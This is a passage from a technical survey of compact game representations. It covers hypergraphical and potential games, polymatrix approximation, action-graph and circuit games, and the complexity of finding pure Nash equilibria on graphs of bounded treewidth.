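In general, a hyperedge can be on one member's minimal list and missing from another's. This cannot happen in an exact potential game, where a single function $\phi$, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. The mixed difference for a group includes a switch by each member, so it has the same value for $\phi$ as for every member's payoff, and a group that passes the test for one member passes it for all.

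Arditti and colleagues conclude that the minimal hypergraph of a potential game is undirected and equals that of the potential. This gives a quick way to rule out a potential. In the concert example, the organiser's profit depends on all the musicians together, but each musician's payoff depends only on their own choice. The large group appears only on the organiser's list, so the minimal hypergraph is directed and the game has no exact potential.

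Up to strategic equivalence, all members of a hyperedge can also share one table. The two-level coordination game with twenty players in teams of four needed 1,600 entries when every member had its own table. With shared tables, it needs 720 entries, 640 for the 160 pairs of players from different teams and 80 for the five teams.

If a hyperedge is on every member's list, its members are all neighbours of one another in the game's graph, so they form a clique. A clique is maximal if no other player is a neighbour of all its members. The potential of a graphical potential game is therefore a sum of local potentials, one for each maximal clique. Trees and grids have no cliques larger than a pair, so pairwise terms are enough for potential games on those graphs.

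Babichenko and Tamuz had already proved the result about cliques in *Graphical potential games*, and Ortiz proves it in *Graphical potential games*, his paper of the same name. Both rely on a connection with Markov random fields, another name for Markov networks. A potential defines a probability distribution over action profiles,

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If everyone except player $p$ has chosen an action, the odds of action $a$ against action $b$ for $p$ are

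$$\frac{P(a, s_{-p})}{P(b, s_{-p})} = e^{\phi(a,\, s_{-p}) - \phi(b,\, s_{-p})} = e^{u_p(a,\, s_{-p}) - u_p(b,\, s_{-p})}.$$

The odds depend only on $p$'s neighbours if and only if $p$'s gains depend only on those neighbours. For example, suppose players A, B and C stand in a line and each earns a point for every neighbour they match. If B plays 0, the odds that A plays 0 are $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, whatever C does. A distribution in which each variable depends on the rest only through its neighbours is a Markov random field on the graph. Babichenko and Tamuz show that, up to strategic equivalence, graphical potential games and positive Markov random fields on the same graph are the same objects.

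By the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, a Markov random field whose probabilities are all positive is a product of factors, one for each maximal clique. The probabilities are positive for every potential game because $e^{\phi(s)}$ is always positive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of local potentials.

Arditti and colleagues reverse the argument. They start with a positive Markov random field and define a game in which every player's payoff is the logarithm of the probability. They then split this payoff into terms for the cliques using their own results, which don't rely on the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, and this proves the theorem. Their hypergraph can also be finer than the list of cliques. If three players are all neighbours and each earns points for matching the other two, the only maximal clique is the whole triangle, but the potential is a sum of three terms, one for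 each pair.

The connection has uses beyond describing games. Ortiz considers players who take turns choosing actions at random, with probabilities that favour better actions and depend only on their neighbours' latest choices. This process is the same as running the Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing samples from a Markov random field. Babichenko and Tamuz use the local potentials to bound how often a single player can switch actions when players make profitable changes one at a time. Ortiz also extends the clique result to potentials that track each player's gains up to a positive weight, but leaves open the case where the potential tracks only whether a change is profitable.

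#### Games without a potential

Every game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game, up to non-strategic terms. When all players have the same number of actions, the normalised harmonic part is a zero-sum game.

In *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, Arditti and colleagues find that splitting a game into its potential and harmonic parts can add edges. Suppose player 1 earns 1 if the sum of three players' actions is even and −1 if it is odd, while players 2 and 3 always earn 0. In the potential part, each player earns 1/3 when the sum is even and −1/3 when it is odd. In the harmonic part, which is the remainder, player 1 earns 2/3 and the others earn −1/3 each when the sum is even, and the signs are reversed when it is odd.

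In both parts, players 2 and 3 affect each other's payoffs, although neither affects the other in the original game. The paper proves that new edges can only join two players who both affect a third, or make a one-way influence mutual. If the payoffs are sums of two-player games, no new pairs appear.

### The nearest game with a chosen hypergraph

The mixed-difference test is exact, so small errors in the payoffs can change its result. If the payoffs are estimated from data, every mixed difference will almost certainly be nonzero, and the minimal hypergraph will be a single hyperedge containing every player. It is then more useful to choose a hypergraph and look for the closest game that fits it.

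Arditti and colleagues give a formula for the closest function in the sense of average squared error. For a hyperedge $J$, let $P_J f$ be the average of $f$ over all actions of the players outside $J$. With two hyperedges $J$ and $K$, the best approximation is

$$P_J f + P_K f - P_{J \cap K} f.$$

The last term subtracts the part included in both of the first two. With more hyperedges, the formula subtracts the averages for overlaps of two hyperedges, adds those for overlaps of three, and continues with alternating signs. If $f$ fits the hypergraph, the formula returns $f$, so it can also fill in the tables after the mixed-difference test has found the hyperedges.

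Averaging the parity payoff over one or more players always gives 1/2, so its best pairwise approximation is the constant 1/2, which contains no information about the game. Pairwise approximation works better for the public good game. For a player with two neighbours, we can project the gain from buying a ladder onto sums with one term for each neighbour.

| Neighbours who buy | none | one | both |
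|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from buying | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Projected gain | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.65 |

Every projected gain is off by 0.25. No other sum of separate effects has a smaller worst error. The mixed difference over the two neighbours is 1 for the true gains and 0 for any sum of separate effects, so the errors in the four profiles must have a mixed difference of 1, and at least one of them must be 0.25 or more in size. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the worst error for any payoff and any group with a nonzero mixed difference.

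#### Carrying an equilibrium back

Suppose the payoffs in a game and its approximation differ by at most $\delta$ in every profile. A player who switches strategies can gain at most $2\delta$ more in the original game than in the approximation, because the payoffs before and after the switch can each differ by up to $\delta$. An $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the approximation is therefore an $(\epsilon + 2\delta)$-Nash equilibrium of the original. If we know the largest difference between the gains from switching in the two games, we can use that number in place of $2\delta$.

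In the projected public good game with three players who are all neighbours, one equilibrium has everyone buying with probability 0.35. The bound guarantees that this is a 0.25-Nash equilibrium of the original game, but the most a player can gain there by deviating is much less. Both neighbours go without a ladder with probability 0.65² = 0.4225, so buying is worth 0.0225 more than not buying. The best deviation is therefore to buy for certain, which gains 0.65 × 0.0225, or about 0.015.

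A small average error does not guarantee a useful bound. Suppose nineteen players each receive 1 for choosing action 1, so they always choose it. A twentieth player loses 0.1 for choosing action 1 but receives a bonus of 1 for it if all the others also choose action 1. The bonus applies in only one of the 524,288 combinations of the others' actions, so a pairwise projection almost erases it, with a typical error of about 0.001. In the projected game, the twentieth player chooses action 0. In the original game, that player could gain 0.9 by switching to action 1, because the others all choose action 1 and the bonus applies.

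The guarantee also concerns incentives only. As Blum and colleagues point out, there may be no exact equilibrium anywhere near an approximate one.

### Approximating the part of the game that players reach

The projection formula can also use weighted averages, with the weights given by a separate probability distribution over each player's actions. Likely profiles then count for more, but in a game, which profiles are likely depends on the equilibrium one is trying to find.

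Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson deal with this circularity by repeating the approximation. Their method starts from some mixed strategies and builds a polymatrix game in which each player's expected payoffs respond to small changes in the others' strategies as they do in the original game. It then finds an equilibrium of the polymatrix game, builds a new approximation at that equilibrium, and so on. Each approximation is the projection onto pairs, weighted by the current mixed strategies.

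In the public good game, starting with each player buying with probability 1/2 gives the projected gains in the table above. If we follow the equilibrium in which all three players buy with the same probability, that probability is 0.35 after one step, 0.3673 after two, and 0.36754 after three. The exact value is $1 - \sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.36754. Starting instead from the profile in which nobody buys gives the earlier polymatrix version, where the probability is 0.3, and the next step gives 0.364.

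If the strategies stop changing, they form an exact equilibrium of the original game, because each approximation gives the correct expected payoff of every action at the strategies it is based on. But the procedure may not converge, and each polymatrix game may have several equilibria. The public good game also has pure equilibria, and a run could end at one of those. The procedure resembles Newton's method for solving equations, which is fast near a solution but can fail far from one.

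Blum and colleagues adapt a related method of Govindan and Wilson to graphical games. The method starts from a modified game with an obvious equilibrium and follows the equilibrium as the modification is gradually removed. Each step requires the rates at which players' expected payoffs change with other players' strategies. A polymatrix approximation uses the same rates. They are quick to calculate when neighbourhoods are small.

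#### Games close to constant-sum polymatrix form

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use a polymatrix approximation to explain why some strategies work against unfamiliar opponents. They study self-play, in which a learning algorithm trains against copies of itself. In a two-player game with a constant total payoff, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value against any opponent, but this guarantee doesn't generally hold with more players.

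They measure a game's distance from the constant-sum polymatrix games, which are polymatrix games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. The distance is the smallest $\delta$ for which some such game matches every payoff to within $\delta$, and a linear program finds it. Unlike the projection, this method minimises the largest payoff error, so it leads directly to a bound on equilibria.

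The algorithms they consider converge to coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the intermediary's advice. New opponents have not heard the same advice, so each player's strategy has to work without it. If players draw their actions independently, each with the same probabilities as before, they form a $2(n+1)\delta$-Nash equilibrium of the original game. Moving to the polymatrix game introduces an error of $2\delta$, removing the correlation multiplies this error by the number of players $n$, and moving back adds another $2\delta$. For three players and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.08.

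Being close to an equilibrium does not make a strategy safe. In one example, an exactly constant-sum polymatrix game, players 1 and 2 can attack each other or player 0, who can relax or defend. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes. If they both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses $\beta$ to each of them.

MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, that the players' strategies come close to an equilibrium in each two-player game. If no player can gain more than $\gamma$ by changing strategy in any of these games, new opponents can reduce a player's payoff by at most $(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$. The condition must hold for all sufficiently good approximate equilibria of the polymatrix game.

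MacQueen and Wright's card game Bad Card shows why it helps to look only at strategies that players would use. A player with a bad card who stays in loses $\beta$ if at least one of the two players with good cards also stays in, and wins $\beta$ if both fold. The mixed difference over the two opponents is $-\beta + \beta + \beta + \beta = 2\beta$, so the game has no polymatrix form. But folding a good card is never sensible, and once they remove that option, the game is exactly constant-sum polymatrix.

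They then tested three-player Leduc poker, a game with eight cards and two betting rounds. They ran a self-play algorithm from many random starting points and fitted a constant-sum polymatrix game to the strategies it learned. Near those strategies, the average values were $\delta = 0.009$ and $\gamma = 0.004$, which give a bound of 0.026 on the loss against opponents trained in separate runs. The bounds were on average 2.5 times the largest losses in matches between the learned strategies.

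Both distances were much larger in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which separately trained players often develop incompatible conventions. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play succeeds in multiplayer Texas hold 'em because good players stay in a part of the game that is nearly polymatrix. The full game is too large for them to check directly, and the Leduc result supports the conjecture only by analogy.

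## Representations based on actions, counts and circuits

Suppose twenty colleagues each decide whether to install a new chat program, and each cares only about how many of the others install it. Everyone's payoff depends on everyone's action, so the graph joins every pair of players and a graphical game needs the full 20,971,520 entries. But each player has only two actions and faces twenty possible numbers of other users, from 0 to 19, so 40 entries per player, or 800 in total, describe the game completely. If all the colleagues have the same payoffs, one list of 40 entries is enough.

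A hypergraph can also shorten the description, depending on how the payoff varies with the count. If installing gives a player a payoff of −0.3 plus 0.1 for every other user, each colleague who installs adds the same amount regardless of what the rest do, so the game is a polymatrix game with 1,520 entries.

Now suppose that installing still costs 0.3, but earns 1 if at least ten others install the program and nothing otherwise. One colleague's installation raises a player's gain by 1 if exactly nine of the other eighteen have installed the program, and otherwise has no effect, so this is not a polymatrix game. Larger hyperedges that each leave out at least one player can't represent it either, because the mixed difference over all twenty players has absolute value 48,620 and would have to be zero. The finest hypergraph therefore has a single hyperedge containing everyone, and the hypergraphical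 description is as long as the payoff table.

### Symmetric, anonymous and congestion games

In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions and the same payoff rule, under which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others chose each action. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden describe symmetric games as the oldest class of games with a short description, studied by von Neumann and Nash. An anonymous game is similar, but each player may have a different payoff rule.

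With $n$ players and $m$ actions, a symmetric game needs

$$m \binom{n+m-2}{m-1}$$

entries, where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to distribute the $n-1$ other players among the actions. An anonymous game needs $n$ times as many. For twenty players, the symmetric game has 40 entries with two actions, 630 with three and about 69 million with ten. Counting therefore works best when there are many players and few actions, the opposite of a two-player game with a large table.

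Neither class covers every game. In a coordination game on a line, for example, a player needs to know what the two adjacent players do, and the total number of players who chose each action does not determine this.

Congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973, describe players who share resources such as roads. Each action is a set of resources. Each resource has a delay that depends on how many players use it, and a player's total delay is the sum of the delays of the resources in its set. With twenty drivers and thirty stretches of road, 600 numbers give all the delays. The description must also list the roads on each route. If every driver has five routes, the full payoff table would have almost $2 \times 10^{15}$ entries.

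Every congestion game has an exact potential, which is the sum, over all roads, of the delays that each road's drivers would have met if they had joined it one at a time. The route choices that minimize this sum are a pure equilibrium, so no congestion game can represent rock-paper-scissors, which has no pure equilibrium.

### Action-graph games

The nodes of an action graph are actions instead of players. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Bhat and Leyton-Brown, 2012) defines a game on such a graph in which each player has a set of permitted actions, and these sets may overlap. An arrow from action $b$ to action $a$ means that the number of players who choose $b$ can affect the payoff of those who choose $a$. An arrow may also run from an action to itself.

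To play, each player in effect places a token on one permitted action. If $\nu(a)$ is the set of actions with arrows to $a$, and $c(b)$ is the number of tokens on $b$, then a player who chooses $a$ receives

$$u_p(s) = U_a\big(c(b) \text{ for every } b \text{ in } \nu(a)\big), \qquad a = s_p.$$

The table $U_a$ belongs to the action, so all players who choose $a$ receive the same payoff.

Bhat and Leyton-Brown's example is a beach with four locations in a row, where vendors sell chocolate or vanilla ice cream. A vendor loses from others who sell the same flavour at the same or an adjacent location, and gains from nearby vendors of the other flavour. In a graph of players, every vendor who could set up near another would need an edge to that vendor. In the action graph, "chocolate at location 1" has arrows only from the chocolate and vanilla actions at locations 1 and 2. A vendor there is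 unaffected by anyone at locations 3 and 4, but would be affected by them after moving to location 4. Dependence that holds only for some of a player's actions is called context-specific.

The size of $U_a$ depends on how many arrows point to $a$. With $d$ arrows, there are at most

$$\binom{n-1+d}{d}$$

combinations of counts, which grows no faster than the $d$-th power of the number of players. Suppose twenty vendors can each sell either flavour at any location. The four actions at the ends of the beach have four incoming arrows each and need 8,855 entries, while the four in the middle have six arrows and need 177,100. The total is 743,820. Treated simply as a symmetric game with eight actions, the same game needs 5,262,400 entries, and its full payoff table would have about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$.

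### Graphical games as action-graph games

A graphical game can be converted to an action-graph game by giving every player a private set of action nodes and, wherever player $q$ affects player $p$, drawing arrows from all of $q$'s actions to all of $p$'s. Only one player can choose each action, so every count is 0 or 1, and the counts at $q$'s nodes show which action $q$ chose. A player whose neighbourhood has $k$ members, with $m$ actions each, needs $m^{k-1}$ entries for each of its own $m$ actions, or $m^k$ in total, the same number as in the original local table. The twenty-player line with two actions each still needs 152 entries.

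The same construction turns any payoff table into an action-graph game with the same number of payoff entries, so action-graph games can represent every finite game. The list of arrows takes extra space, but it is small compared with the payoffs whenever there are enough payoffs to make storage a problem.

After the conversion, one can look for arrows to remove. In the concert with an organiser and ten musicians, suppose that cancelling costs the organiser a fixed sum, regardless of which musicians turn up. The action "cancel" then needs no incoming arrows and only one entry, while "go ahead" still needs 1,024. With two entries for each musician, the total falls from 2,068 to 1,045.

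The saving can be much larger when a player has many actions. Suppose a buyer chooses one of ten shops, each of which has set a high or a low price, and the buyer's payoff depends only on the chosen shop's price. In a graphical game, the buyer's table has 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 entries. An action-graph game needs only 20, because the payoff from choosing a given shop depends on one price. Polymatrix tables have 200 entries for the buyer, but most of these are zeros for shops the buyer did not choose.

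### Function nodes

An action's payoff may depend on a combination of several counts without depending on each one separately. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat illustrate this in *Action-Graph Games* with players who each open a coffee shop in one block of a city grid or stay out of the market. A shop's payoff depends on how many shops are in the same block, how many are in the surrounding blocks and how many are elsewhere.

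On a grid of 25 blocks, a basic action graph needs arrows from all 25 blocks to each block. With twenty players, the tables would have about 35 trillion entries, most of them duplicates. Jiang and colleagues therefore add function nodes, which no player can choose. A function node receives arrows from actions or other function nodes, computes a value from their counts or values, and passes it on. To keep the values well defined, arrows among function nodes must not form a cycle.

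The coffee shop game can be represented with two function nodes per block, one that counts the shops in the surrounding blocks and one that counts those farther away. Each block's table then needs one entry for each way of dividing the nineteen other players among four groups: those in the same block, those in the surrounding blocks, those farther away and those who stay out. That makes 1,540 entries per block and 38,500 for the grid, plus one for the action of staying out.

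The parity payoff, which small hyperedges could not represent, becomes equally simple. If all twenty players have the same payoffs, a function node can compute whether the number who chose action 1 is even or odd. Each of the two actions then needs two payoff entries, so four entries describe the whole game. For the chat program, a function node can compute whether enough colleagues have installed it.

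Function nodes also make anonymous games compact. Players with different payoffs cannot share an action node, because everyone at a node has the same payoff table. Instead, each player gets a separate node for each action, and each action gets a function node that counts the players who chose it. This gives the 800 entries of the chat-program game. Without the function nodes, the separate action nodes would require the full payoff table.

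A road example from Jiang and colleagues shows how this differs from a congestion game. Twenty users choose between two roads that are identical except for a $1 toll on one. Two users value a second of delay at $1, and the other eighteen value it at 10 cents. The game can be described with 80 entries, using four action nodes, one for each type of user on each road, and two function nodes that count the users of each road.

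Jiang and colleagues point out that this is not a congestion game. When an impatient and a patient user share a road, the delay they cause each other costs the impatient user ten times as much, so the game has no exact potential. But if we measure all costs in seconds, the delay counts equally for both. The toll then counts as 1 second for an impatient user and 10 seconds for a patient one, and we can add it as a separate resource for each user. The result is a congestion game with the same equilibria, so we can use it to find an equilibrium of the original game, although it does not preserve the payoffs in dollars.

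### Polymatrix games and sums of payoffs

Function nodes alone do not give polymatrix games a compact representation, because an action's table would still need an entry for every combination of payoffs from the player's two-player games. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow an action's payoff to be a weighted sum of the values at the nodes with arrows to that action, which requires no such table.

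For a polymatrix game, each player again has private action nodes. For every player $p$ and opponent $q$, a function node receives arrows from the actions of both and contains $p$'s payoff table for their two-player game. Each of $p$'s function nodes has an arrow of weight 1 to each of $p$'s actions. Twenty players with two actions each need 380 function nodes with four entries each, for a total of 1,520 entries, the same number as in the original polymatrix form.

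A function node can also receive arrows from the actions of three or more players, so hypergraphical and multi-hypermatrix games fit the same construction without additional payoff entries. Congestion games fit it too. For each road, one function node counts the users and a second gives the delay for that count. A route's payoff is the sum of the delays on its roads, each with weight −1.

This extended form combines groups of players, counts and dependence on particular actions, but it makes the graph less informative. An arrow from a function node shows that some combination of actions matters, but a reader has to know the function to see which one.

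### Calculating with counts

A shorter list of payoffs saves time only if an algorithm can use it directly. In the chat-program game, the formula for an expected payoff has $2^{19}$ = 524,288 terms for each of a player's actions, one for every combination of the others' choices. Jiang and colleagues instead calculate the probability of each count by adding one player at a time. If the $k$-th of the other players installs the program with probability $x_k$, and $P_k(j)$ is the probability that exactly $j$ of the first $k$ install it, then

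$$P_k(j) = (1-x_k)\,P_{k-1}(j) + x_k\,P_{k-1}(j-1).$$

Starting from $P_0(0) = 1$, the nineteen steps calculate 209 probabilities. The expected payoff is the sum of the last twenty, each multiplied by its matching payoff.

In a larger action graph, the same method tracks the counts at all the nodes with arrows to the chosen action and treats every other action as "elsewhere". For basic action-graph games, the running time is polynomial in the number of payoff entries. With function nodes, the method requires a way to add each player's contribution separately. This is possible for sums, parity and maximums, the last of which can represent the winning bid in an auction. For other functions, Jiang and colleagues turn the calculation into a Bayesian network problem, which can be solved quickly when the network has small treewidth but can take exponential time in other cases.

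They compared their programs with versions that use the full payoff table. In the equilibrium tests, both versions followed the same path to the same equilibrium, so any difference in speed came from how each version calculated expected payoffs.

| Test | Full payoff table | Action-graph game |
|---|---|---|
| Entries for coffee shops, 80 players, 25 blocks | $1.2 \times 10^{115}$ | about 2.2 million |
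| Entries for coffee shops, 4 players, 400 blocks | $1.0 \times 10^{11}$ | about 8,000 |
| One expected payoff for coffee shops, 80 players, 25 blocks | too large for memory | about 1 second |
| Equilibrium of a job-market game, 16 players | too large for memory | 24 minutes on average |
| Equilibrium on random action graphs, 4 players, 16 actions | about 2 hours | about 3 minutes |

In the job-market game, players choose among 13 combinations of field and level of education and compete with those who make the same or a similar choice. With six players, the action-graph version was about 100 times faster. The largest instance had twenty players and took 860 seconds. Its full payoff table would have about $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ entries (the paper gives $9.4 \times 10^{134}$, which does not match its formula).

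The payoff table was faster for very small games, because keeping track of counts takes extra time. The new method was faster for larger games, but the tests used games with the kind of structure that action graphs exploit. It also makes each step towards an equilibrium faster without reducing the number of steps. On a grid of 16 blocks with twelve players, most but not all runs finished within a day.

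In basic action-graph games, all players choose at once and know the payoffs. *Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) extends them to players with private information. For games played in stages, the usual counterpart of a graphical game is a multi-agent influence diagram, a directed graph with separate nodes for decisions, chance events and payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the player knows when making it, and arrows into a payoff show what it depends on. *Temporal Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer, 2012) combines stages with counts of how many players choose each action. It shows that the resulting description can be much shorter than a direct influence diagram when only these counts matter, or when dependence holds only for some actions.

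### Payoffs computed by a circuit

A function node can contain any function, so a single node could compute a player's whole payoff. Circuit games apply this idea to every player. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) gives each player a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". The circuit takes the action profile as a string of zeros and ones and outputs the player's payoff as a fraction.

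Circuits can replace essentially every representation from which a computer can calculate payoffs efficiently, with at most a polynomial increase in size. Up to that increase, they are the most compact of the general forms. They can also be short where the others are long, because a circuit can compute payoffs from any formula that is quick to evaluate, whether or not it involves counts or small groups.

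Circuits cannot give every game a short description. If all payoffs are 0 or 1, there are $2^{20{,}971{,}520}$ different games with twenty players and two actions each. A description of $L$ bits can distinguish at most $2^L$ games, so most of these games need about 21 million bits in any representation.

It can also be hard to tell from a circuit which players affect whose payoffs, whereas a graph shows this directly. Suppose there are n players, and player 1 earns 1 if player n chooses action 1 and some formula about the actions of players 2 through n − 1 is true, and earns 0 otherwise. Then player n affects player 1's payoff exactly when the formula can be true, and deciding whether it can is NP-hard.

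Expected payoffs are even harder to compute. Schoenebeck and Vadhan start with a circuit that has $n$ inputs and outputs 0 or 1. They assign each input to a player and add another player who chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 1/2 and the circuit's output. If the other players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected output is the fraction of the $2^n$ input combinations for which the circuit outputs 1. Calculating this payoff exactly therefore means counting those combinations. Such counting problems form the class #P, and researchers generally believe they are much harder than the problems in NP.

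The same difficulty arises in checking an equilibrium. The players who control the inputs can play matching pennies in pairs, so that their only equilibrium is to choose 0 and 1 with equal probability. Choosing the circuit's output is then a best response for the additional player exactly when at least half of the input combinations produce a 1. By contrast, Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that one can check a mixed equilibrium of a graphical game in polynomial time by calculating each player's expected payoffs from its local table.

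Estimating an expected payoff is much easier than calculating it exactly. A program can draw action profiles at random, run the circuit on each one and average the results. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, about 38,000 samples put the average within 0.01 of the true value with 99.9 per cent probability, however many players there are. Sampling can check an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium when $\epsilon$ is not too small and each player has few actions. Each additional decimal place requires about a hundred times as many samples, so the method is impractical for exponentially small errors.

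A second difficulty is that a short circuit can accept exponentially many actions. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show this with a single player who can either take a payoff of 0 or choose an input and receive the circuit's output. Taking 0 is optimal only if no input makes the circuit output 1, and proving that is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Sampling does not help, because the problem is the number of actions, and each action's payoff is already easy to calculate. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) also uses circuit games as its general model, but it avoids this difficulty by fixing the number of actions per player and letting only the number of players grow.

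## Pure equilibria and the width of the graph

Checking whether a given profile is a pure equilibrium is easy, but finding out whether a game has one is much harder. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved that this question is NP-complete for graphical games with three actions and at most three neighbours per player. Schoenebeck and Vadhan later proved it for two actions.

Gottlob and colleagues' proof turns a logical formula into a game with one player for each variable and each clause. A clause player's neighbours are the players for the variables in that clause. Each player can choose "true", "false" or a third action, $u$. If the variable players' actions make every clause true, all players can earn their highest payoff, and none of them wants to switch. If a clause is false, its player switches to $u$. The clause's variable players then prefer $u$ too, which makes the clause player return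 to "false", and the variable players then return to "true" or "false". When the formula has no solution, some player always wants to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

With at most two neighbours per player, the graph consists of separate lines and rings, and the problem becomes easy.

### One constraint per player

For each player, we can list the combinations of actions in its neighbourhood in which its own action is a best response. A profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when every player's list includes the combination played in its neighbourhood. Gottlob and colleagues use this to turn the game into a constraint satisfaction problem, a well-studied type of problem in which each variable needs a value and each constraint allows only certain combinations of values. The players are the variables, their actions are the values and the lists are the constraints.

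Suppose players A, B, C, D and E stand in a line. The first four play the public good game with ladders, so each wants to buy (action 1) exactly when no neighbour buys. E earns a point for choosing the same action as D. A program can work along the line, storing only pairs of actions for the last two players it has reached. It starts with the pairs for A and B in which A plays a best response. It then stores a pair for B and C if some stored pair for A and B has the same action for B, and that action is a best response to the actions of A and C. It continues in this way along the line.

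| Players | Pairs that survive |
|---|---|
| A and B | 01, 10 |
| B and C | 00, 01, 10 |
| C and D | 00, 01, 10 |
| D and E | 00, 01, 10 |

E wants to match D, so only 00 remains from the last row. D can go without a ladder only if C buys one. B therefore does not buy, and A does. In the game's only pure equilibrium, A and C buy ladders and the others do not.

If both end players in a line of four copy their neighbours and the two in the middle play the ladder game, the same procedure leaves no pair, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

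For a hundred players with two actions each, the method needs fewer than 800 checks, while the game has about $10^{30}$ profiles. Ahunbay and colleagues describe the extra step for a ring, which is to repeat the method for every possible pair of actions by the first two players, keeping that pair fixed each time.

### The graph behind the search

The program must store two actions at a time because B's constraint involves both A and C. The search therefore depends on the graph of Daskalakis's Markov network, which joins every two players who appear in the same neighbourhood. This graph can have a much larger treewidth than the original. For the regulator and the nineteen firms, the treewidth rises from 1 to 19.

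Daskalakis limits this growth with a simple construction. Take an arrangement of the original graph into bags and add to each bag all the neighbours of its members. If the original treewidth is $w$, each bag grows from at most $w + 1$ players to at most $k(w+1)$, so a program has to consider at most

$$m^{k(w+1)} = \left(m^k\right)^{w+1}$$

combinations per bag. A full local table has $m^k$ entries, so for a fixed treewidth the work is polynomial in the size of the game, even if some neighbourhoods are large.

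Gottlob and colleagues obtain a broader result by working with the hypergraph of neighbourhoods. They find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time for graphical games of bounded hypertree width, and they show that bounded treewidth implies bounded hypertree width. Hypertree width is roughly the number of hyperedges needed to cover the largest bag. A game in which everyone affects everyone has the largest possible treewidth, but its hypertree width is 1 because a single hyperedge covers all its players.

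Their method can also avoid equilibria that are worse for everyone than some other pure equilibrium. It does this by finding a pure equilibrium that maximizes one player's payoff, so no other pure equilibrium can be better for everyone. The method does not extend to strong equilibria, in which no group can change its actions together so that every member gains. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete even when the hypergraph has no cycles.

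Daskalakis uses the Markov network to give each profile a weight, which is the product of one factor per player. The factor is 1 if the player's action is a best response and a small number $\epsilon$ otherwise, so the pure equilibria are the profiles with weight 1. With $\epsilon = 0$, standard methods for Markov networks find every combination of actions in a neighbourhood that occurs in some pure equilibrium. These combinations describe all the pure equilibria compactly, even if there are exponentially many. With a positive $\epsilon$, one can use random sampling to search for profiles in which only a few players want to switch, but the search is not guaranteed to succeed.

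Daskalakis also shows that the method allows the treewidth to grow slowly with the number of players $n$. If $m$ and $k$ are fixed and the treewidth is at most $c \log n$, the number of combinations per bag still grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. The method also appeared in a 2006 paper by Daskalakis and Papadimitriou.

### Which graphs are easy

Jiang and Safari asked whether low treewidth is the only property of a graph that makes pure equilibria easy to find. In directed graphs, they are also easy to find when the game has no cycles of influence, whatever the treewidth. More generally, a player who affects nobody else can be left out of the search, since that player always has a best response to what the others do. Removing this player may leave another who affects nobody, so the step can be repeated until everyone who remains affects someone.

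Jiang and Safari consider any class of directed graphs that a computer can list and whose neighbourhoods stay below a fixed size. They prove that the pure equilibrium problem on such a class can be solved in polynomial time if and only if the remaining graphs have bounded treewidth. In an undirected graph every influence may run both ways, so only isolated players are removed, and the condition is that the graphs themselves have bounded treewidth.

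The "only if" part relies on a conjecture about fixed-parameter algorithms. A problem with a parameter $q$ is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time $f(q)$ times a fixed power of the input size, where $f$ can grow very fast. The clique problem, which is to find $q$ points in a graph that are all joined to one another, is W[1]-hard, and researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

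To prove hardness, Jiang and Safari must build difficult games on whatever graphs the class contains, so they can choose only the payoffs. They encode another hard problem in the players' best responses and add "failure" actions. When the actions in a player's neighbourhood don't fit the encoded problem, the player has to choose a failure action, and failures spread along the arrows. Since every remaining player affects someone, the failures eventually reach a cycle. The players on the cycle then play a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so no pure equilibrium exists.

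This theorem is consistent with Daskalakis's result for treewidth of order $\log n$, because Daskalakis fixes the number of actions, while Jiang and Safari let it grow with the game.

#### When players share tables

Jiang and Safari use the name "coloured hypergraphical games" for their extension with shared local tables. Knowing which players share a table can make a hard class of games easy. Suppose ten suppliers deal with ten shops, and each supplier-shop pair has two negotiators, one for each side. A negotiator's payoff depends on the actions of the other negotiator, the supplier and the shop, while the payoffs of suppliers and shops depend only on their own actions. The game has 220 players and a treewidth of at least 10, which increases with the number of suppliers and shops.

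If all players of the same kind (suppliers, shops, suppliers' negotiators or shops' negotiators) have the same table, we can replace the game with a four-player game that has one player of each kind. Any pure equilibrium of the small game gives a pure equilibrium of the large game in which players of the same kind act alike. Conversely, in any pure equilibrium of the large game, the actions of the first supplier, the first shop and their two negotiators form a pure equilibrium of the small game, because these four players depend on nobody else. So the large game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the small game does, though it may also have equilibria in which players of the same kind act differently.

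Jiang and Safari generalise this example. Their condition for coloured games is that each hypergraph, once players who affect nobody are removed, is equivalent in this sense to one of bounded treewidth.

### A correction to an accepted algorithm

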